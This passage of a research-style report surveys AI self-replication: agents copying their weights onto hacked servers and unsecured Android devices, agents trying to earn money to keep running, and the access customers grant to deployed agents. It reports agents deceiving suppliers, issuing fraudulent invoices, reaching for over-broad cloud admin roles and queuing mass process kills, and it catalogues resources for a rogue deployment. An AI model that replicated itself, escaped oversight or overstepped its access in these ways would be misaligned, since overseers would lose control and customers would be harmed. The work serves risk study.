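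Agents using Claude or GPT called those models through their providers' interfaces and installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copying Claude or GPT. The researchers had stored the files for Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, on the starting machine. The open models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in nine of 47 such runs and refused in another 77.

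The step-by-step results are more useful than the headline rates for judging starting resources. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights there in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, transferred the weights in all 35 and produced 29 working copies. Nearly all of the improvement came in transferring the weights and getting them to run. Giving the older model a login would hardly have helped, because it could already break in easily under these conditions.

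Air and colleagues also let copies make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes with no human intervention, installing itself on each and passing on the original prompt. The researchers had rented all four machines, equipped them with suitable GPUs and planted a different flaw in each of the three targets. The next target always appeared under the same name. This single run shows that a chain is possible, but not how often chains succeed.

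In separate container tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again without refusals. The researchers saved each successful copy and used it as the starting point for many attempts at the next target. At those rates, a single agent would have about a one in a thousand chance (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06) of getting through all three. Better models would raise this figure quickly, because the improvements at each target multiply.

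An agent that takes over a machine has to find one that is reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, but it does not need a payment card or a verified identity. Air and colleagues think finding such a machine is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and they did not test it. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, reports on a similar prototype from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow that runs its AI model on the GPUs of the computers it compromises.

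### Home devices in place of servers

The need for data-centre GPUs rules out most of the world's computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether cheap internet-connected devices could replace these GPUs. The study combines several experiments with quite different starting points.

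In the end-to-end trials, researchers placed an agent running GLM-5.2, a large open model, on one device in an isolated network of eight. The devices were emulated Android devices, meaning software imitations running on cloud machines. To spread, the agent had to find neighbouring devices, install a model on each and start the next generation. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, it reached all eight devices in four of the five trials and seven in the other.

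The devices had a developer port that accepted connections without a password. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the results as an upper bound and say, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. If the devices had required a password, the same agent could have done no better and might have done much worse. The bound doesn't cover stronger models, which could still outperform GLM-5.2 on protected devices.

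GLM-5.2 also installed a different model instead of itself, the far smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them, so the installed model would probably have been unable to continue by itself. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, the researchers expect them to match GLM-5.2 in these tests by the end of 2026 and think small weight-based replicators could be possible soon afterwards.

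In a separate experiment on real hardware, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and spread a model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word), so a 500-token answer would take over 20 minutes. The experiment shows that such boxes can run a fairly capable model, though very slowly. The researchers divided up and installed the model themselves, so no agent had to get into the boxes.

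Small models did well at setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B got Llama running on eight of nine types of hardware. 华尔街见闻 reports that in another test, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when later agents inherited notes from earlier ones. Those notes are also a starting resource, because a record of earlier agents' mistakes gives an agent an advantage that a test of a fresh agent would not measure.

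### What each design assumes away

The four designs start after different obstacles. The table covers the main version of each test.

| Test | Money | Identity | Access to the next machine | Suitable hardware | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Free machine | Key in the prompt | Supplied on request | GPU supplied | None; a time limit stood in for discovery |
| Liu and colleagues | Cluster already provided | The agent's existing role | Part of the job | Supplied | A process that removes instances |
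| Air and colleagues | Researchers provided the machines | Not needed | Through a planted flaw | GPU supplied | None |
| Zhou and Freeman, emulated devices | Not needed | Not needed | Through a port with no password | Emulated devices supplied; the agent installed the software | Some security steps removed |

None of the four tests requires the agent to pay for anything or prove its identity. Only the Shanghai test includes a process that works against the agent's copies, and that process follows a fixed rule. A human administrator who noticed a new deployment would probably delete it as well.

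For this reason, a high success rate in these tests does not conflict with a low one in a test of opening accounts. Suppose that an agent needs a machine before it can copy itself, and can get one only by opening an account. Then:

P(copy) = P(account) × P(copy, given an account)

The identity check in *RepliBench* bears on whether an agent can obtain an account, and the Fudan test on whether it can then complete the copy. If an agent obtained an account in 1% of attempts and then completed the copy 70% of the time, it would succeed in 0.7% of attempts overall. Neither test alone would give this overall rate. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues similarly judged that the models they tested in *RepliBench* succeeded on many components but posed no credible threat of replicating.

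Both factors in the formula should come from the same model under matching conditions, so one can't simply multiply a *RepliBench* score by a Fudan score. The formula also doesn't apply to an agent that can take over a machine, as in the Palisade test. Such an agent's chance of copying itself depends on finding and entering a suitable machine, which is much easier when it is given a named target with a planted flaw.

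The Fudan and Palisade tests also end early, counting a copy as soon as it answers a query. A copy on a rented machine would have to keep paying to stay online. Air and colleagues put the price of the single GPU that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At that rate, one copy would need about $720 to $1,440 to stay online for 30 days.

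## How much do tests of earning money depend on the budget they start with?

If a copy of an agent needs $720 to $1,440 a month for its computer, it must start with that money or earn it. Several groups have tested earning by giving an agent a sum and recording whether it grows. The best agents of 2026 multiply their money many times over in a simulated shop, but in most trials with real customers they have lost some of it. Many of the agents that lost money still had plenty left at the end of the trial, so a bigger budget would probably not have prevented their losses.

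### How long a budget lasts

Suppose an agent has a budget B, pays costs of c per hour and earns an income of r per hour. If c is greater than r, the money lasts for T hours:

T = B / (c − r)

An agent with $500 that rents eight graphics processors, at an illustrative $2.50 an hour each, spends $20 an hour. With no income, it can run for 500/20 = 25 hours. If it earns $15 an hour, it lasts 100 hours. If it earns $19 an hour, it lasts 500 hours, and if it earns $20 an hour, it can run indefinitely.

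A smaller agent lasts longer on the same budget. Air and colleagues give a rate of $1 to $2 an hour for the single GPU that runs their smallest replicating model, so $500 keeps one copy online for about 10 to 21 days. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that could support themselves financially, mentions a similar operating cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, an inexpensive model.

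If an agent spends more than it earns, doubling its starting budget doubles the time before it runs out of money but doesn't change the gap between its costs and income. The starting budget therefore delays the agent's failure without making it self-sustaining.

The sum can still decide the outcome if the agent must pay something before it can earn anything. If this entry cost is F and the first income arrives after t hours, the agent needs:

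B ≥ F + c × t

Suppose stock and a deposit cost $300, running costs are $2 an hour and the first customer pays after 50 hours. The agent needs $400 to last until that payment. An agent given $350 fails however good the business would have been, while one given $400 can continue indefinitely if it earns more than $2 an hour from then on. A test with one fixed sum therefore cannot always distinguish an agent that is bad at business from one that started with too little money.

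### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches for wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and tells a helper agent to fill the machine. The simulation provides premises, a mailbox and customers. A run lasts for 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

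The best model of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task for five hours. But Claude's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. Agents often assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine too early, and then got sidetracked instead of waiting. In that worst run, Claude still had more than 90% of its starting money when it declared the business closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

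Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini five times with each of three starting sums: $100, $500 and $2,500. They counted the items it sold rather than its final wealth, which a larger starting sum would raise automatically. It sold far fewer items with $100 than with $500. It sold slightly more with $2,500, but the runs varied so much that the researchers drew no clear conclusion.

An entry cost would produce this pattern. At $2 a day, $100 covers 50 days of fees if the agent buys nothing, and every order for stock shortens that time. An agent with $500 has 250 days and can afford a few mistakes. Above $500, GPT-4o mini's problems had little to do with money.

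Changing the daily fee gave a similar result. At $5 a day, every run ended before day 100, when $500 would run out with no income. With no fee, the money could last forever, but sales did not increase. The agent tended to get stuck in a loop, waiting for the next day.

This appears to be the only published test of earning money that varied the starting sum with the model held fixed. It used a weak model by current standards and only five runs per setting, so it is weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would use an extra $2,000. Some newer benchmarks address related questions. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) varies the budget to see whether agents change their choice of tools, but it tests how they spend money, not whether they can earn it. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six simulated coffee firms differ in their role and starting resources, but the tested model always runs the same firm. *AutoVend*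 (2026) compares vending operations of different sizes, but a larger operation also involves more work.

### What current models make from $500

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the $2 daily fee but runs for a full simulated year. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. An agent that did nothing would run out of money on day 250, so it needs some income to last the year.

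Current models end with far more than the $500 they start with. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance, $15,515, about 31 times its starting budget. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Claude Opus 5 made $11,182. They all started with the same amount, so the budget cannot explain the differences. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, so models still have room to improve.

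The models' success depends partly on behaviour that real suppliers might not tolerate for a year. Andon Labs found that all three models it added in September deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, which in effect added to its budget.

The $2 daily fee may also be a small part of what the agent pays. A web summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens in the agent's instructions. Andon Labs says a model outputs 60 to 100 million tokens per run. If the charge applied to all of them, the agent would owe $6,000 to $10,000 over the year. Including the fee, its costs would be about $18 to $29 a day, and without sales its $500 would last 17 to 27 days instead of 250.

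### Real businesses with $300 to $1,000

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs launched 15 real businesses for a new test, described in *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, payment processing through Stripe, web hosting and an email account, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The agents could start sub-agents but had no human help, and they were not allowed to contact potential customers uninvited.

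After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. Claude's made 11 sales and lost $203 on average, while Gemini's made one sale and lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra's made no sales but ranked first because they lost only $89. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. It was correct over those 77 hours, though, because a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. *CoffeeBench* lets readers compare each model with doing nothing by including a simulated firm that only waits.

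The biggest loss was $503, at a business selling printed funeral programmes, so every business kept about half of its starting sum or more. None closed for lack of cash, but an agent with $10,000 might have chosen a more ambitious plan.

An earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), had a similar outcome. Seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent about $360 of their combined $2,100 on purchases. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, in one case for more than 40 hours without a break.

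They also used about $2,800 worth of calls to their models, which is more than all their starting money, so Bottleneck Labs must have paid for at least part of it separately. With these calls included, the average agent cost about $6.27 an hour to run, and its $300 would have lasted only 48 hours.

The payment account mattered too. Qwen 3.8 used Stripe to invoice strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. This took hardly any budget, but it required an account that could issue invoices. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, so the $0 revenue does not show whether anyone would have paid.

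Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a previous trial in which the agent took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. It started with $350, a bank account, a payment card, a computer and unlimited use of its model. After 24 hours it had $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447, which presumably includes the cost of the model.

The table applies the runway formula to these losses, assuming the agent keeps losing money at the same rate, but some of the spending, such as launch advertising, may not recur.

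| Agent and trial | Starting sum | Average loss | Length | How long the sum would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, MMM-Bench | $1,000 | $89 | 77 hours | 36 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2, MMM-Bench | $1,000 | $203 | 77 hours | 16 days |
| Gemini 4 Neon, MMM-Bench | $1,000 | $256 | 77 hours | 13 days |
| Seven models, purchases only | $300 | $51 | 72 hours | 17 to 18 days |
| Seven models, purchases and model use | $300 | $451 | 72 hours | 2 days |
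| GPT-5.6 Sol, fall in cash balance | $350 | $99.50 | 24 hours | 3.5 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, total reported loss | $350 | $447 | 24 hours | 19 hours |

The MMM-Bench losses probably leave out most of the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra spent $65 per business on advertising, which leaves only $24 of its average loss for everything else. If the losses do leave out most of the running cost, an agent that had to pay it would run out of money sooner than the table suggests.

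These trials were also very short. GPT-6 Astra's simulated profit averaged about $41 a day, so even at that rate it would have made only around $130 in 77 hours. Many human founders also lose money in their first three days. The results are good evidence that these agents could not support themselves immediately, but weaker evidence about what they could do in six months.

### Trading with equal sums

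Budget size has a more direct effect in trading, because a trader's profit usually grows with the amount invested. An agent that trades also needs no suppliers, premises or customers of its own.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid without human intervention. The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, and between $4,126 and $5,799 for the other four. Together, the models lost about 30% of their money.

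Giving the models equal starting sums makes it fair to compare them, but doesn't show how the size of the sum affects survival. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent costs $1 an hour to run, or $384 for the 16 days. Qwen3 Max's gain of 22% on $10,000 would pay for that several times over. The same percentage gain on $500 would bring in only about $112, so an equally skilled agent would fail to cover its costs. It would need to start with about $1,700 to break even.

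That calculation depends on the gain continuing, and one result over 16 days is poor evidence that it would. DeepSeek's position rose and fell considerably during the contest. The four models that lost more than 40% of their money would have lost a larger amount if they had started with more.

### What mattered more than the cash

Agents running the longest-running real shops were given much more than money. In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the instructions Anthropic published, the starting balance is a placeholder, and the agent goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. The instructions also list a storage address, an email account and people at Andon Labs who would restock the shop for an hourly fee.

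Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money over time during the first phase, in 2025, and that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. By the end of the second phase, the shop was making a profit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes the improvement to more powerful models and better tools, but adds that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. Because the models and tools changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

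A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices did worse. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and was soon in financial ruin after the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters from the Wall Street Journal manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. A larger starting budget would mainly have increased the amount the agent could give away.

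The largest starting sum did not guarantee success either. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to *World's first AI store manager*, Luna had $100,000, which it used to sign a lease, negotiate with suppliers and hire staff. That is 200 times the budget in Vending-Bench 2. By September 2026, a reporter had visited the shop and found no customers, and it was losing money fast, according to Slashdot. In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a café with a lease already signed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a strong first two weeks, although good sales do not necessarily mean a profit.

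The trials differ most clearly in whether the agent had to find its own customers.

| Trial | Starting sum | Supplied besides the money | Source of customers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500, simulated | Machine, storage, email | Part of the simulation | $15,515 for the best model |
| Project Vend | Set in the instructions | Shop, storage, email, paid human labour | Staff of the host office | Loss, then profit with newer models and tools |
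| Newspaper kiosk | $1,000 | Kiosk, a second agent as chief executive | Staff of the host office | Ruin |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | The agent arranged the lease, suppliers and staff | The shop had to attract them | Losing money in September 2026 |
| MMM-Bench | $1,000 | Bank account, card, Stripe, hosting, email | The agents had to find them | All 15 businesses lost money |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's app | $350 | Working app, bank account, card, computer | 61 existing users; the agent had to find more | No new revenue |

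Agents with ready customers did better on the whole, although the newspaper kiosk shows that customers can also ruin a business run by a gullible agent. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) fits this pattern, with more than $14,000 in sales from seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, made real improvements to its app but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users. The comparison is not controlled, since the trials also differed in model, product and length.

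The trials cannot show how much a verified identity or a bank account helps an agent, because the organisers of the real businesses supplied both and never tested an agent without them. The only relevant result is from RepliBench, where all seven models failed the identity check. An agent that fails this check could not open a business bank account, and would find it hard to receive or spend a budget of any size. An agent that works inside an existing company may have the company's identity, bank account and customers from its first day.

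## What access do customers grant to deployed agents?

Most agents in ordinary use work inside an existing environment, such as a developer's laptop, a company's cloud account or an employee's mailbox, and use accounts the customer has already opened. Since April 2026, some payment and hosting companies have also offered official ways for an agent to get a card or an account.

The best evidence on how much access customers grant is about coding agents, which commonly get broad access. For office agents, personal assistants and payment agents, most of the evidence is product documentation, which describes default settings and what customers can allow, but not what they choose.

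An agent can often access more than its user meant to share. For example, a developer might ask an agent to repair a website when the folder containing the code also holds a file with a cloud password. She meant to share only the code, but the agent can read the password too.

### Coding agents on a developer's machine

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands through a shell, the text interface for controlling a computer. It usually runs under the developer's user account, so it can open any file and use any saved login that the developer can, unless something restricts it further. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents from public documents and correspondence with developers. Three of them, all developer tools, asked the user to confirm sensitive operations such as file edits and shell commands.

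Many users let the agent work without these confirmations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers use up to early 2026, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them probably stopped approving each step and watched for problems instead.

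Anthropic published newer figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

| What Anthropic counted | Result | Why the figure needs care |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% | Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks switched off | 25% | Frequent users count many times |
| Users who had switched off the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Doing so once is enough |
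| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% | A rule can be narrow |

Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program written in its language, so an agent with permission to use Python can do nearly everything the developer can. It is unclear whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. The share of active users who had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell is about 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second.

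A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers, who may reject dangerous commands more often. Still, asking a person for approval probably doesn't provide much protection late in a long session.

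Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen another default. Large organisations had to opt in at first. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode also ignores permission rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

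The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the other 11% would have gone ahead. Auto mode also limits only what the agent does with the developer's access, and leaves the agent's logins unchanged.

Customers can also restrict the access itself. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a study of AI agents doing social science, includes a settings file for Claude Code that allows every shell command and file edit but blocks web searches and common download commands. It also stops the file-reading tool from opening the folders where developers usually keep server keys and AWS credentials. These prohibitions would be weak on their own, because an agent that can run any program could write a short script to download a page or open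 a file. The sandbox that the settings also switch on probably provides stronger protection, because it limits what running programs can access. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine of their 30 agents, although others may have undocumented ones.

### Permissions that are wider than the task

Agents that work with email, documents or customer records usually reach them through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without revealing the password. The user approves one or more scopes, such as permission to read or send messages.

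Even a carefully chosen scope can cover much more than the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that scopes specify the kind of operation but not the items or amounts involved. If a user asks an agent to answer one email, for example, the ordinary permission to send mail also lets it write to everyone else the user knows. Some limits can't be set in advance because they depend on facts the agent learns during the task. The paper's example is a payment of a quarter of the user's bank balance.

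The developer who builds the agent also decides how broad a scope to request. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published permission tables, which cover 517 programming interfaces. When several scopes would authorise the same operation, Google lets the developer choose. The tables don't show how often developers choose a broad scope.

*SkillScope* (2026) provides some evidence of what agents do with excess permissions. It examines agent skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent to teach it a task. Researchers turned the skills into 16,743 test tasks and confirmed that in 7,033 of them, or 42%, the agent did something the task didn't require. These extra actions usually came from the skill's written instructions, so a user who installs a harmless-looking skill may get an agent that uses more of her access than she expected.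 But the researchers generated the tasks themselves, so the 42% doesn't measure how often real requests go wrong.

### Office agents, browser agents and personal assistants

Thirteen of the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued are enterprise platforms, which companies use to build agents for work such as sales, support or human resources. Eight of the 13 use connectors to customer databases and can update the records. The platforms generally allow agents a narrower range of actions than coding tools do.

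Approval often depends on how the agent starts. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, actions require approval by default when a company sets up an agent. But the company can also have the agent start automatically when data changes, and it can then work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found six platforms on which an event such as a new email can start an agent that completes its task without human involvement. HubSpot's agents are still mostly limited to the company's own databases and tools, so they typically get much less access than an agent running on a developer's laptop.

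Browser agents can work on any website where the user is logged in, which may include their email, shopping accounts and employer's systems. Four of the 30 agents ask for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before a checkout and runs in a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with limited network access from its terminal. Perplexity's Comet works on its own once the user gives it a task, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for it.

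Companies document less about how customers can monitor and stop these agents. Ten of the 30 provide a detailed record of actions, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only warn users who reach a limit. For many enterprise agents, it was unclear whether customers could inspect individual runs. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that can act autonomously, including HubSpot's, did not. Staufer and colleagues worked from documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so a feature that seems to be missing may only be undocumented.

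The evidence on personal assistants is weaker still. An OpenClaw assistant can run on the owner's computer or on a rented server. AWS's *Relevant News for Oregon* (2026) describes a ready-made version on Amazon's servers that isolates each session in a sandbox. An assistant on a personal laptop may have no sandbox. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions access to card numbers and open payment services, but this is a plausible guess about some owners, not a measurement.

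### Agents with cloud roles

A cloud role is a set of permissions in a company's cloud account. An agent can use a person's role or have its own.

AWS's documentation on its China site explains how a user can have an agent manage cloud resources. The user installs AWS's command-line tool and signs in, and the tool then renews the credentials every 15 minutes for up to 12 hours. The short-lived credentials limit the damage if somebody steals one, but the agent can still do anything the signed-in user is allowed to do.

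AWS has also begun to offer agents separate identities. Tech Newsday's *AWS lets AI agents take control of virtual desktops* (2026) describes a preview in which each agent logs in to a cloud desktop under its own name. A separate login makes the agent's actions easier to observe, because an agent that uses an employee's login leaves records that look like the employee's. The company can also withdraw the agent's access without locking out the employee.

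Anthropic has published an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the task required.

Anthropic does not report whether the cloud provider would have accepted the command. If it would have, the agent's existing login could already grant administrator rights, although the task only involved reading bills. The person making the request lent the agent a login for a small administrative job and probably never thought of this as granting administrator access.

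In a second case, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a Kubernetes cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose both cases to show its classifier working, and neither involves an outside customer. They show that an agent can have access to broad credentials even at a company that thinks hard about the problem, but not how common this is elsewhere.

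The most powerful agents in these sources worked inside AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The agents' permissions help explain why a small one was plausible. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an agent operated by a staff member can usually use that employee's normal tools, including those that start jobs in the cloud. Access to the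 models' weights was more restricted, and at Anthropic and OpenAI two people had to approve it. The companies could redact information or leave the exercise without explanation, so the public report may omit relevant details. AI company employees also have far more computing power to give an agent than most customers do.

### How an agent pays

Payment companies have built narrower grants than cloud providers. Stripe's consumer wallet, Link, offers one of the best documented systems. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from April 2026, and Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describe a purchase that works roughly like this:

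1. The customer signs in to Link, adds her identity and payment details, and connects her agent.
2. She asks the agent to buy something. It finds the item and sends Link a spend request for a certain amount at a certain seller.
3. Link notifies her, and she approves or rejects the request.
4. If she approves, Link gives the agent a card number or payment token that works once.
5. The agent uses it to complete the purchase without ever seeing her real card or bank number.

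Customers can manage connected agents and track what the agents spend in Link. In April, customers had to review every purchase, but Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and decide when an agent could act without further approval. The service is open to customers in the United States and Canada, but sellers can be elsewhere.

The customer approves a maximum amount, which doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right product. Link warns that customers are responsible for everything the agent buys, including a different product it buys by accident. An agent with permission to spend $40 on a shirt could buy the wrong shirt, but it could not use the same credential to buy a second one.

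The token in step 4 is a shared payment token, which Stripe's *Shared payment tokens* describes as a limited reference to a stored payment method, with a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry date. Stripe explains to sellers that each token works only for the seller who receives it. A stolen token is therefore much less useful than a stolen card number.

According to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*, an agent using the same wallet can also request information from the customer's connected bank accounts. This access doesn't let the agent move money from those accounts, but the agent can use it to see how much money they hold.

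Products for businesses give agents a more permanent means of payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the financial company Mercury began issuing company cards to agents in August, so they no longer need to borrow an employee's. A month later, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), the payments company Ant International introduced a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions. With either product, the business still has to be the customer, and the agent does not gain a legal identity.

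A cap on each payment can leave total spending unlimited. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports on a wallet planned by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that would give agents a balance in a digital currency tied to ordinary money. Its spending controls apply to each payment separately, so under a $20 limit an agent could make 50 payments and spend $1,000 if the wallet held that much. When Cloudflare announced the wallet in August, users could only reserve a name for it.

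### Can an agent open a hosting account officially?

An agent can now open a hosting account through an official channel if it acts for a customer who has already identified herself. Cloudflare (2026) announced such a system with Stripe on 30 April. It is part of Stripe Projects, a command-line tool for setting up online services. The process has five main steps:

1. The user signs in to Stripe. If she has no payment method on file, the agent asks her to add one.
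2. The agent searches a catalogue of services and chooses what it needs.
3. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare creates an account in her name. If she already has a Cloudflare account, she must grant access to it.
4. Cloudflare returns a credential that the agent can use.
5. For paid services, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, and the agent can buy a web address and put an application online.

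By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider. An agent that uses three providers can therefore spend $300 a month, according to Stripe's documentation. Stripe lists more than 60 providers, so the theoretical maximum at the default setting is over $6,000 a month, although hardly any project would need them all. A customer who wants to cap the total has to set limits for each provider that add up to it.

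The catalogue covers several resources that replication tests treat as separate obstacles, including hosting, email, telephone services and OpenRouter, which sells access to many AI models. A signed-in customer with a card on file can therefore give an agent most of these through one tool. Stripe still describes the tool as a developer preview, so the commands may change.

Once a user has signed in and has a payment method, the only human step Cloudflare requires is accepting its terms of service. Stripe's tool has an option for scripts and agents to accept a provider's terms without asking. The documentation doesn't explain how this option fits with Cloudflare's rule. A person might agree to the terms once in general and not be present when the agent opens a particular account.

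Access also tends to last longer than the task. Once a customer connects a provider to her Stripe account, the connection remains until she removes it. The tool keeps an encrypted copy of the credentials and writes another copy to a plain text file in the project folder. Only the developer's user account can read this file, but a coding agent usually runs under that account. Stripe instructs agents never to display the credentials, but a model may not obey. Removing a service shuts it down but leaves the old credentials on the computer until somebody deletes or overwrites them.

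In June, Stripe added protections that Banna describes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Customers can now set a separate cap for each provider and keep different credentials for development and for the live product. Agents use the development credentials by default. This works well if the agent can't reach the live credentials, but a developer who keeps both sets on one machine may not get the full benefit.

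Cloudflare has also removed the need for a signed-in user in one limited case. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, describes how any agent can put a small web program online without an account. If the agent tries the normal command without a login, the tool displays a message about the temporary option. The agent can then use that option without asking anybody, and it receives a credential and a link that a person can use to take over the account. Cloudflare deletes the account after 60 minutes if nobody claims it. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* (2026) explains that the time limit reduces the risk from abandoned programs.

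Amazon is more restrictive. AWS does not let anyone create a standalone account through its command-line tool or API, but an organisation with a management account can create member accounts by command. An agent with a sufficiently powerful login to that account could therefore open new AWS accounts without using a sign-up page. Few tasks would require such a login, and it would be one of the largest grants of access a customer could make.

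### Typical grants and the largest ones

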